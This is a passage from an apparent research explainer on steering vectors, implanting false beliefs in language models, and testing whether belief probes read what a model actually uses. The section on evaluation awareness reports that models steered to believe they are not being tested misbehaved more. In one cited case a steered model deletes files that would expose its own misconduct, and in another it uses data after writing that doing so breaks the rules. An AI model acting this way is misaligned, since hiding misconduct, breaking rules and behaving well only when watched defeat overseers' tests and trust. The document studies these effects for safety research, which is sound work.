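- Later events are supposed to have happened after that date, so the model knows nothing about them.

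A response counted as belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source in its reasoning or answer. Training made the model use unfamiliar false facts much more often, including in estimates several steps removed from the fact. But the most egregious facts were hard to implant. The beliefs were also weaker when challenged than those in models trained on one fact at a time. In one test, the user asked the model if it was sure, then told it that authoritative sources said the opposite, and the model often backed down.

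Beliefs about events after the model's training cutoff also did badly, although the model had no knowledge that contradicted them. Sutradhar and Roger think it tended to cite the prompt because it had no other source for such facts, and so failed their test. Steering adds no text to cite, so a steered belief about something the model can't check might be more likely to survive than these figures suggest, but nobody has tested this.

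### Making a model act as if nobody is testing it

The main practical reason to inject a false belief is to make a model believe, during a safety test, that it is in ordinary use. A model that recognises the test may behave better than it would with real users. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and some try to remove it by steering.

A model has to use clues in the prompt, such as a suspiciously convenient set of emails, to infer that it is being tested, whereas it already knows Australia's capital. The write-up of the Gemma 3 experiment suggests that steering against "a hazy, inferred fact" may do less damage than steering against a clear one. In the worked example, the hazy belief would be the one at 80%, which steering almost erases. But a long task can supply new clues. If each implausible detail added 1 to the log odds, the model would be back above 50% after five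 of them, though this is an extrapolation from the formula rather than an experimental result.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau steered four models with reasoning switched on. They built the steering vector from 16 pairs of prompts, one telling the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They took the pairs from Hua, Qin, Marks and Nanda's *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), which they say found that steering could make outputs more like those in deployment. They then gave the steered models 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark, and GPT-5.4 scored each answer from 0 (no sign that the model thought it was being tested) to 3 (the model changed its behaviour because of the test).

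| Model | Largest rise in average score when steered toward "this is a test" |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | about 1.5 |
| Olmo3-7B | about 0.7 |
| Olmo3-32B | about 0.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | irregular, with many empty answers |

The smaller model in each family responded more clearly, which fits the Gemma 3 results. The comparison is rough because the layers tested differed between the large and small Olmo models.

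The models were being tested, so steering them toward test awareness pushed them toward a true belief. Steering them toward the false belief that they were in ordinary use made no consistent difference, because they almost never mentioned a test even without steering. Answers could run to 2,048 tokens, but each got a single score, so the experiment can't show whether awareness faded or returned partway through an answer. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) also reports that steering reasoning models toward or away from test awareness changed how safely they behaved, and that the effect differed between models.

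Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) gives the most detail on steering toward a false belief. Anthropic took fourteen vectors linked to test awareness, such as ones for fictional content or for a test as opposed to a conversation, and steered against them at every token. On 100 scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, the unsteered model never misbehaved, and more than 80% of the time it said it might be in a test. Every vector made it mention testing much less often. Some also made it misbehave, in at most 8 or 9% of scenarios. Ten random vectors of the same length reduced the mentions by less and caused no misbehaviour.

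The effect depended on the scenario. Misbehaviour rose from zero to at most a few percent in 50 tests of research sabotage, and stayed at zero in tests about financial crimes. An earlier version of the model responded more strongly, so the training in between seems to have made the model's good behaviour depend less on recognising that it was being tested.

Anthropic also steered the model during 50 audits, each a multi-turn conversation with another AI system. Several vectors again reduced talk of testing and increased misbehaviour, so steering can have these effects in long conversations if it stays on. But Anthropic gave each conversation an overall score and didn't track whether the model realised partway through that it was being tested. It also had to steer less strongly than in the shorter scenarios to keep the model from breaking down, which suggests that the range of usable strengths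 narrows in longer conversations.

One example in the card suggests that a steered assumption might last because the model never examines it in its chain of thought. The unsteered model refuses to delete files that would expose its misconduct. The steered model does its routine tasks and then deletes them, without writing any reasoning about the deletion. Anthropic thinks the vector may have put the model into a mode where it takes every available action, or may have damaged its reasoning. In another example, the steered model writes that using certain data breaks the rules, then uses the data anyway. As in the lime case, the model still had the relevant knowledge but didn't act on it.

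Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview gives more direct evidence that steering can work by reducing deliberation. The model was generally less likely to act destructively when it thought first. Vectors for feeling peaceful or relaxed made it think less and act destructively more often, while vectors for frustration or caution had the opposite effects. So steering can stay effective by shortening the reasoning that might have opposed it.

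Stronger steering can also backfire. When Anthropic amplified a feature for unsafe code in a model that was searching for passwords, the model often called the task unsafe and refused to continue. This happened at strengths well below those that made its text incoherent. Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents disapproval of unsafe code as well as the concept itself. A vector for "Sydney" presumably doesn't include any such disapproval.

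If a model talks less about being tested after steering, that doesn't prove it believes it is in ordinary use. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on that model's system card, reports that steering reduced the model's stated awareness of being tested but could leave its unspoken awareness largely intact. In such cases, the false belief may never have taken hold.

### Factors tied to reversion

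These results and those on recovery suggest that a steered belief is most likely to revert when it contradicts a firm fact, the model is large, and the model still has a long answer to write after the steering stops. Experimenters have tested each part of that prediction, but not on steered false facts in a chain of thought.

| Factor | Tested | Conjectured |
|---|---|---|
| Firmness of the original belief | Training struggled to implant the most egregious falsehoods | Firm facts return sooner after steering |
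| Contrary text | Examples in the prompt outweighed an active vector when the answer was one word | The model's own reasoning has the same effect |
| End of steering | Far more restarts succeeded once the off-topic vector was gone | False facts also revert once steering stops |
| Steering strength | Off-topic answers restarted most often at middling strength | Reversion of false facts peaks there too |
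| Model size | False answers were harder to induce in larger Gemma 3 models | Larger models also revert more often once a false answer has appeared |
| Amount of deliberation | Vectors that reduced thinking made destructive actions more common | Beliefs last longer under vectors that shorten the reasoning |
| Type of belief | Nobody has compared facts with beliefs about the model's situation in one model | Beliefs about the model's situation are easier to displace, but new clues can restore them |

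## What does reversion say about what a belief probe reads?

Researchers usually conclude that a probe has found the belief a model uses if the probe predicts the model's answer from its residual stream and steering along the probe's direction changes that answer. Marks and Tegmark use one-word tests to support their truth direction in this way. Cox and colleagues are more careful, arguing that a direction representing an early answer must both predict and influence the final answer, but that a direction could do both and still represent something else.

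Suppose a steered model writes that Sydney is Australia's capital, reasons for three paragraphs and finishes with Canberra. This reversion may be evidence against the probe, because if steering had changed the belief the model uses, the model should have kept using the new one. The reversion has at least four possible explanations, though, and only two of them count against the probe. The probe's score later in the same answer can help tell them apart.

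### Four explanations

The model may have worked out the capital again. In that case the probe could be right, because the model held the false belief for a while and then dropped it. The probe's score should then stay on the Sydney side while the reasoning relies on Sydney, cross near the correction and not cross back. It should not cross in runs that end in Sydney.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, saw changes like this without steering. They trained probes on the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B to predict the final answer to a multiple-choice question from any point in the reasoning. On a question about Python 3, the probe for R1 reached 90% confidence in the answer that fits Python 2. At the 38th step, R1 considered the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched. On general-knowledge questions, R1 changed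 course, for example by backtracking, less than half as often per step when the probe had been at least 90% confident throughout.

It was less clear whether the probe's prediction or the text changed first. On the same questions, R1 reconsidered its answer about twice as often in the ten steps after a jump in the probe's prediction as at other times. For GPT-OSS, the text tended to change first, and the results depended on the length of the window. So a real change of belief is possible even if the probe's score moves only after the text has changed.

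The probes in that experiment also combined activations from all the tokens so far. Probes that read a single token performed near chance, and the single-token probes that Esakkiraja and colleagues trained for tool decisions became less accurate early in the reasoning. An experimenter should therefore check that a probe still works at later tokens in unsteered runs before interpreting its score there.

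The probe may instead pick up a by-product that accompanies the belief but doesn't produce the answer. For example, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that truth probes in early layers mainly capture whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. Such a probe classifies affirmative sentences well but gets their negations backwards. If the Sydney probe reads a by-product, its later score should stop matching the model's answer. It might return to the Canberra side while the model is still arguing for Sydney, or stay on the Sydney side after the model has corrected itself.

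A pure by-product shouldn't change answers when steered, so this explanation has to account for the flips. They could occur because steering along the probe's direction changes both the belief and something unrelated to it. Suppose one number in the residual stream equals the belief plus an unrelated disturbance, and a second equals the disturbance alone. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, which gives w = (1, −1) and reads the belief perfectly. But the average difference between the two classes is (1, 0), because the disturbance averages out. Steering along w changes the first number, which can flip the answer, but it also changes the second, which has nothing to do with the belief.

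Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether real models behave this way. They compared directions ranging from the kind that best separates two classes to the plain difference of means, for truthfulness and sentiment, in three instruction-tuned models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They set the strength of each direction so that it disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best steering directions were at least as close to the difference of means as the best probes were. Cox and colleagues used the difference of means for both probing and steering, which avoids the worst of this problem, though a difference of means can also contain by-products.

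In some cases a probe finds a strong signal, but steering along it barely improves the model's answers. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter model on a number puzzle in which the solver combines six numbers to reach a target and can back out of dead ends. Probes predicted whether the model would end with a correct solution, with an AUC of about 0.94 by the end of the reasoning. The researchers then steered along the probe direction, along the difference of means and along a vector trained to make correct final answers more likely. When they steered attention heads, the best vectors corrected five wrong answers across 256 problems but also made three or four right answers wrong. Steering at more points in the reasoning changed more answers, mostly for the worse.

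*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar failure for seven ways of choosing a correctness direction, though on small samples. Both results show that a signal can be easy to read but useless for control. They apply only partly to beliefs, because steering toward Sydney favours a particular answer, while steering toward "correct" doesn't indicate which numbers to combine.

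The probe may instead have read what the model was about to say. If so, its score should follow the text from sentence to sentence, even when the model is only playing a part. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) trained a probe to tell right from wrong first answers, then kept it fixed while a user asked the model to answer again. Qwen2.5-7B kept 81 of its wrong answers, and the score rose on 79 of the 80 distinct questions involved. A truth probe's score should not rise when the model repeats a mistake. The score also fell when right answers turned wrong, so it was still sensitive to truth. The pattern found some support in Llama-3-8B but did not hold up on new questions in four other models.

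Role-play gives a more direct test, and the results conflict. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) prompted Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures such as Darwin. The model asserted outdated science, but its truth probe's scores changed little, which suggests that the probe was not simply tracking the next statement. However, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a direction for factual answers in Gemma 3 27B reversed within a few turns once the prompt declared an "opposite day". After the direction was refitted to withstand that prompt, it still reversed on questions about the topic of a long role-play, though it held for general science questions. The same probe score may therefore mean different things early and late in a conversation.

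Finally, the steering may have been too weak or off target. The score in the layers above the steering should then return to the Canberra side as soon as the vector is removed, or should never have left it. The effect of steering can depend heavily on the question. Sadeghi and Becker steered models toward answering "I don't know" on questions the models got wrong. Abstentions rose by 18 to 44 percentage points where the wrong answer had varied from sample to sample, but by only 2 to 5 points where the model kept giving the same one. Timing can matter too. Lampinen and colleagues found that steering along the same direction had very different effects at different points in a conversation. This kind of reversion gives no information about the probe, and the experimenter has to try other strengths, layers or vectors.

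### Steering raises the score whatever the model believes

The obvious way to follow a steered belief is to watch the probe's score while the vector is on. This fails if the experimenter steers along the direction that the probe reads. By the same algebra as in the log-odds formula, the score w · h at a steered token becomes

w · (h + αw) = w · h + α‖w‖²

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The second term is the same whether the model has adopted the false belief, ignored the vector or collapsed into repeating one word.

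The term is also large. If w is the difference of means, the average score gap between the two classes is ‖w‖², so a strength of 1 raises the score by that gap. The strength of 8 in the Messi example would raise the score by eight times the average gap between "yes" and "no" questions. Cox and colleagues avoided the problem by taking their scores in unsteered runs.

Subtracting α‖w‖² from the probe's score doesn't fix the method. Steering adds the vector after a certain layer, and the activations up to that point, at the current token and all earlier ones, depend only on the text. The remaining score, w · h, is therefore exactly what an unsteered model would get from reading the same text. The same is true at tokens written after the steering stops. So a probe at the steering layer can measure the effect of the written words, but it can't detect any other lasting effect of the vector.

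To look for a trace of earlier steering, an experimenter needs a second probe, trained in a higher layer and read at tokens that received no vector, because the cache can carry the trace only there. Even a higher probe is a poor test at steered tokens, because an added vector can remain in the residual stream for many layers. The attention probes that Boppana and colleagues used have a similar problem, since they pool over all the tokens so far, including any steered ones.

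A method that Lampinen and colleagues used to measure factuality would remove much of the artefact. They put a yes/no question to the model, filled in each answer in turn, and took the difference between the two scores:

margin = score of the true answer − score of the false answer

An experimenter could pause a steered run at several points, copy it, and add "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" with each answer. The margin is the probe's score for "Yes" minus its score for "No". If both answer tokens receive the same vector, α‖w‖² appears in both scores and cancels. In a higher layer, a margin that turned negative would mean that steering had made "No" look truer than "Yes", whereas a general push toward "true" would have raised both scores. Because the experimenter supplies the answers, the margin also depends less on what the model was about to say.

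### Measures that do not use the steered direction

An independent measure avoids the problem. Sutradhar and Roger used one to check whether the model internally represented the false facts in their prompts as false. Their Jacobian lens translates a middle-layer activation into words. It multiplies the activation by a matrix that approximates how changes in that layer affect the last one, then applies the model's final step, which scores every word in the vocabulary. At each token, they counted how many of the ten top-scoring words came from a list of 50 English and Chinese words such as "wrong" and "mistaken".

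When Qwen3-8B had just read a false fact in its prompt, an average of 0.53 of the ten words were on the list, compared with 0.007 for a true fact. After the model was trained to accept facts from a marked part of the prompt, the averages were 0.013 for false facts and 0.010 for true ones. Part of that drop came from the training making the models less likely to flag falsehoods in general, since their counts were also lower for false statements outside the marked part.

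Across models, the lens's falsity counts agreed with the results of a test in which a user challenges the model's answer. The original model had the highest count and stuck to the false fact in 0.6% of conversations, while two trained versions had low counts and stuck to it in 47% and 55%. The agreement was weaker across individual facts. In one trained version, facts with higher counts were less likely to survive the objections (a correlation of −0.37), but in the other there was no relationship.

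Sutradhar and Roger did not steer their models, and steering could distort the lens's output. The lens multiplies by a matrix J, so an added vector αv contributes αJv to the result. A vector that points from false statements to true ones could by itself push words like "wrong" out of the top ten. An experimenter should decode αJv first and count words only at unsteered tokens.

Challenging a model requires no access to its activations. Slocum and colleagues told models that they had been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked the models to find the errors in a passage that assumed the false fact, and had a second model argue against the fact for four turns. Models often abandoned false facts given in a prompt, but mostly kept those learned by training on synthetic documents, except for the most absurd. In a separate test, Qwen3-32B reasoned for up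 to about 1,200 tokens, and the extra reasoning did not consistently weaken its implanted beliefs. A model that had settled on an answer early in its chain of thought rarely changed it.

Standard truth probes missed the difference between these two kinds of belief, rating the false fact as true and the real one as false in both prompted and trained models. Probes trained to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements succeeded for most facts but failed on the most plausible ones. Their success didn't prove that the model disbelieved the falsehoods, because one such probe relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how ordinary a text seems. Someone who had only the standard probe would have concluded that prompting creates lasting beliefs.

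Sturgeon and colleagues found a mismatch in the other direction. They gave Llama 3.3 70B three kinds of training: imitation of a historical figure's answers, deeper character training, and training on harmful examples of a kind that makes a model misbehave broadly (emergent misalignment). On their scale, the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

| Training | Rise in the truth-probe score of false claims | Claims defended when challenged | Claims used in later reasoning |
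|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating a historical figure | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Character training raised the probe score less than half as much as emergent misalignment did, yet the character-trained model defended its false claims slightly more often. The comparison is rough because the claims were about different subjects, but it is a good reason to report a probe score and a behavioural test together.

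The experimenter has to challenge a steered belief after the steering stops, because otherwise the vector will also influence the model's reply. The experimenter can also interrupt the reasoning at several points, ask for an immediate final answer each time, and compare the answers with the probe's scores, as Boppana and colleagues did without steering.

### A lasting answer does not prove the probe right

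Persistence doesn't confirm that a probe reads beliefs either, because once a model has written "The capital is Sydney", those words alone may sustain the belief through the rest of its reasoning. In Cox and colleagues' replacement test, which used no steering vector, misleading reasoning changed many answers. Tran found the same with a single phrase. Asking a model to answer again, or agreeing with it, almost never corrected a mistake. Stating the right answer corrected at least four times as many mistakes, and stating a plausible wrong answer turned many right answers wrong.

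Text can also keep a probe's score in place. Lampinen and colleagues replayed conversations that other models had written, and the factuality scores in Gemma 3 reversed much as they did when Gemma itself took part. So both the answer and the later score can stay on the Sydney side even if the vector only chose one early word. Any other way of getting that word into the text, including prefilling it, would then have worked as well, and the persistence would not show anything special about the direction that the probe found.

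### A five-condition test

An experimenter can separate these possibilities by running the same questions under five conditions.

| Condition | When the vector is on | What the condition adds |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | Never | The original answer, and how often it varies by chance |
| One token | Last token of the prompt | Whether one push lasts, with unsteered tokens throughout the reasoning |
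| Every token | Reasoning and answer | The full effect, including the push on the answer's own words |
| Stopped before the answer | Reasoning only | The effect without the push on the answer's own words |
| Replay | Never, while the model reads the steered reasoning and then answers | The effect of the written words alone |

The last three conditions should share the same reasoning text. The model writes it once with the vector on at every token, and the experimenter then lets it finish in three ways: with the vector still on, with the vector off, and with the vector off and a clean cache. The differences between flip rates then correspond to the three routes by which steering can reach an answer:

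- direct push on the answer = every token − stopped before the answer
- cache = stopped before the answer − replay
- text = replay − no steering

In an invented example, 3% of answers flip without steering, 58% with every token steered, 40% when steering stops before the answer and 31% in the replay. The direct push then accounts for 18 points, the cache for 9 and the text for 28. With 100 questions, a flip rate near 35% has a standard error of about 5 points, so an effect of 9 points is easy to miss. Using the same reasoning text across conditions helps because each question can then be compared with itself. Every steered condition also needs a random-direction control.

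Vitenko's replay and Tak and colleagues' steering of the reasoning alone are precedents for parts of this design, but neither targeted a false fact.

The table below lists what an experimenter could conclude from each result. The scores come from a probe in a layer above the steering, applied to unsteered tokens.

| Result | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| The answer never leaves Canberra, and neither does the score | The steering was too weak or off target, which says nothing about the probe |
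| The answer reverts and the score crosses back near the correction | The probe may read the belief, and the model recovered the fact from its own knowledge |
| The answer reverts but the score stays on the Sydney side | The probe reads a by-product |
| The score follows every statement, even in role-play | The probe reads what the model is about to say |
| The answer flips only while the vector acts on the answer's own words | The vector chooses words, and there is no evidence of a lasting belief |
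| The answer stays with Sydney just as often in the replay | The text carries the answer, which says nothing special about the probe |
| After steering stops, the answer stays with Sydney more often than in the replay, the score agrees, few falsity words appear and the answer survives a challenge | The direction probably sets something that the model uses as a belief |

The result in the bottom row would be the strongest support for a probe, but it wouldn't show that the probe's direction is the only one with this effect, or the best. Repeating the test with a neighbouring direction, such as another point on Sadeghi and Becker's range, would show how much the result depends on the exact direction.
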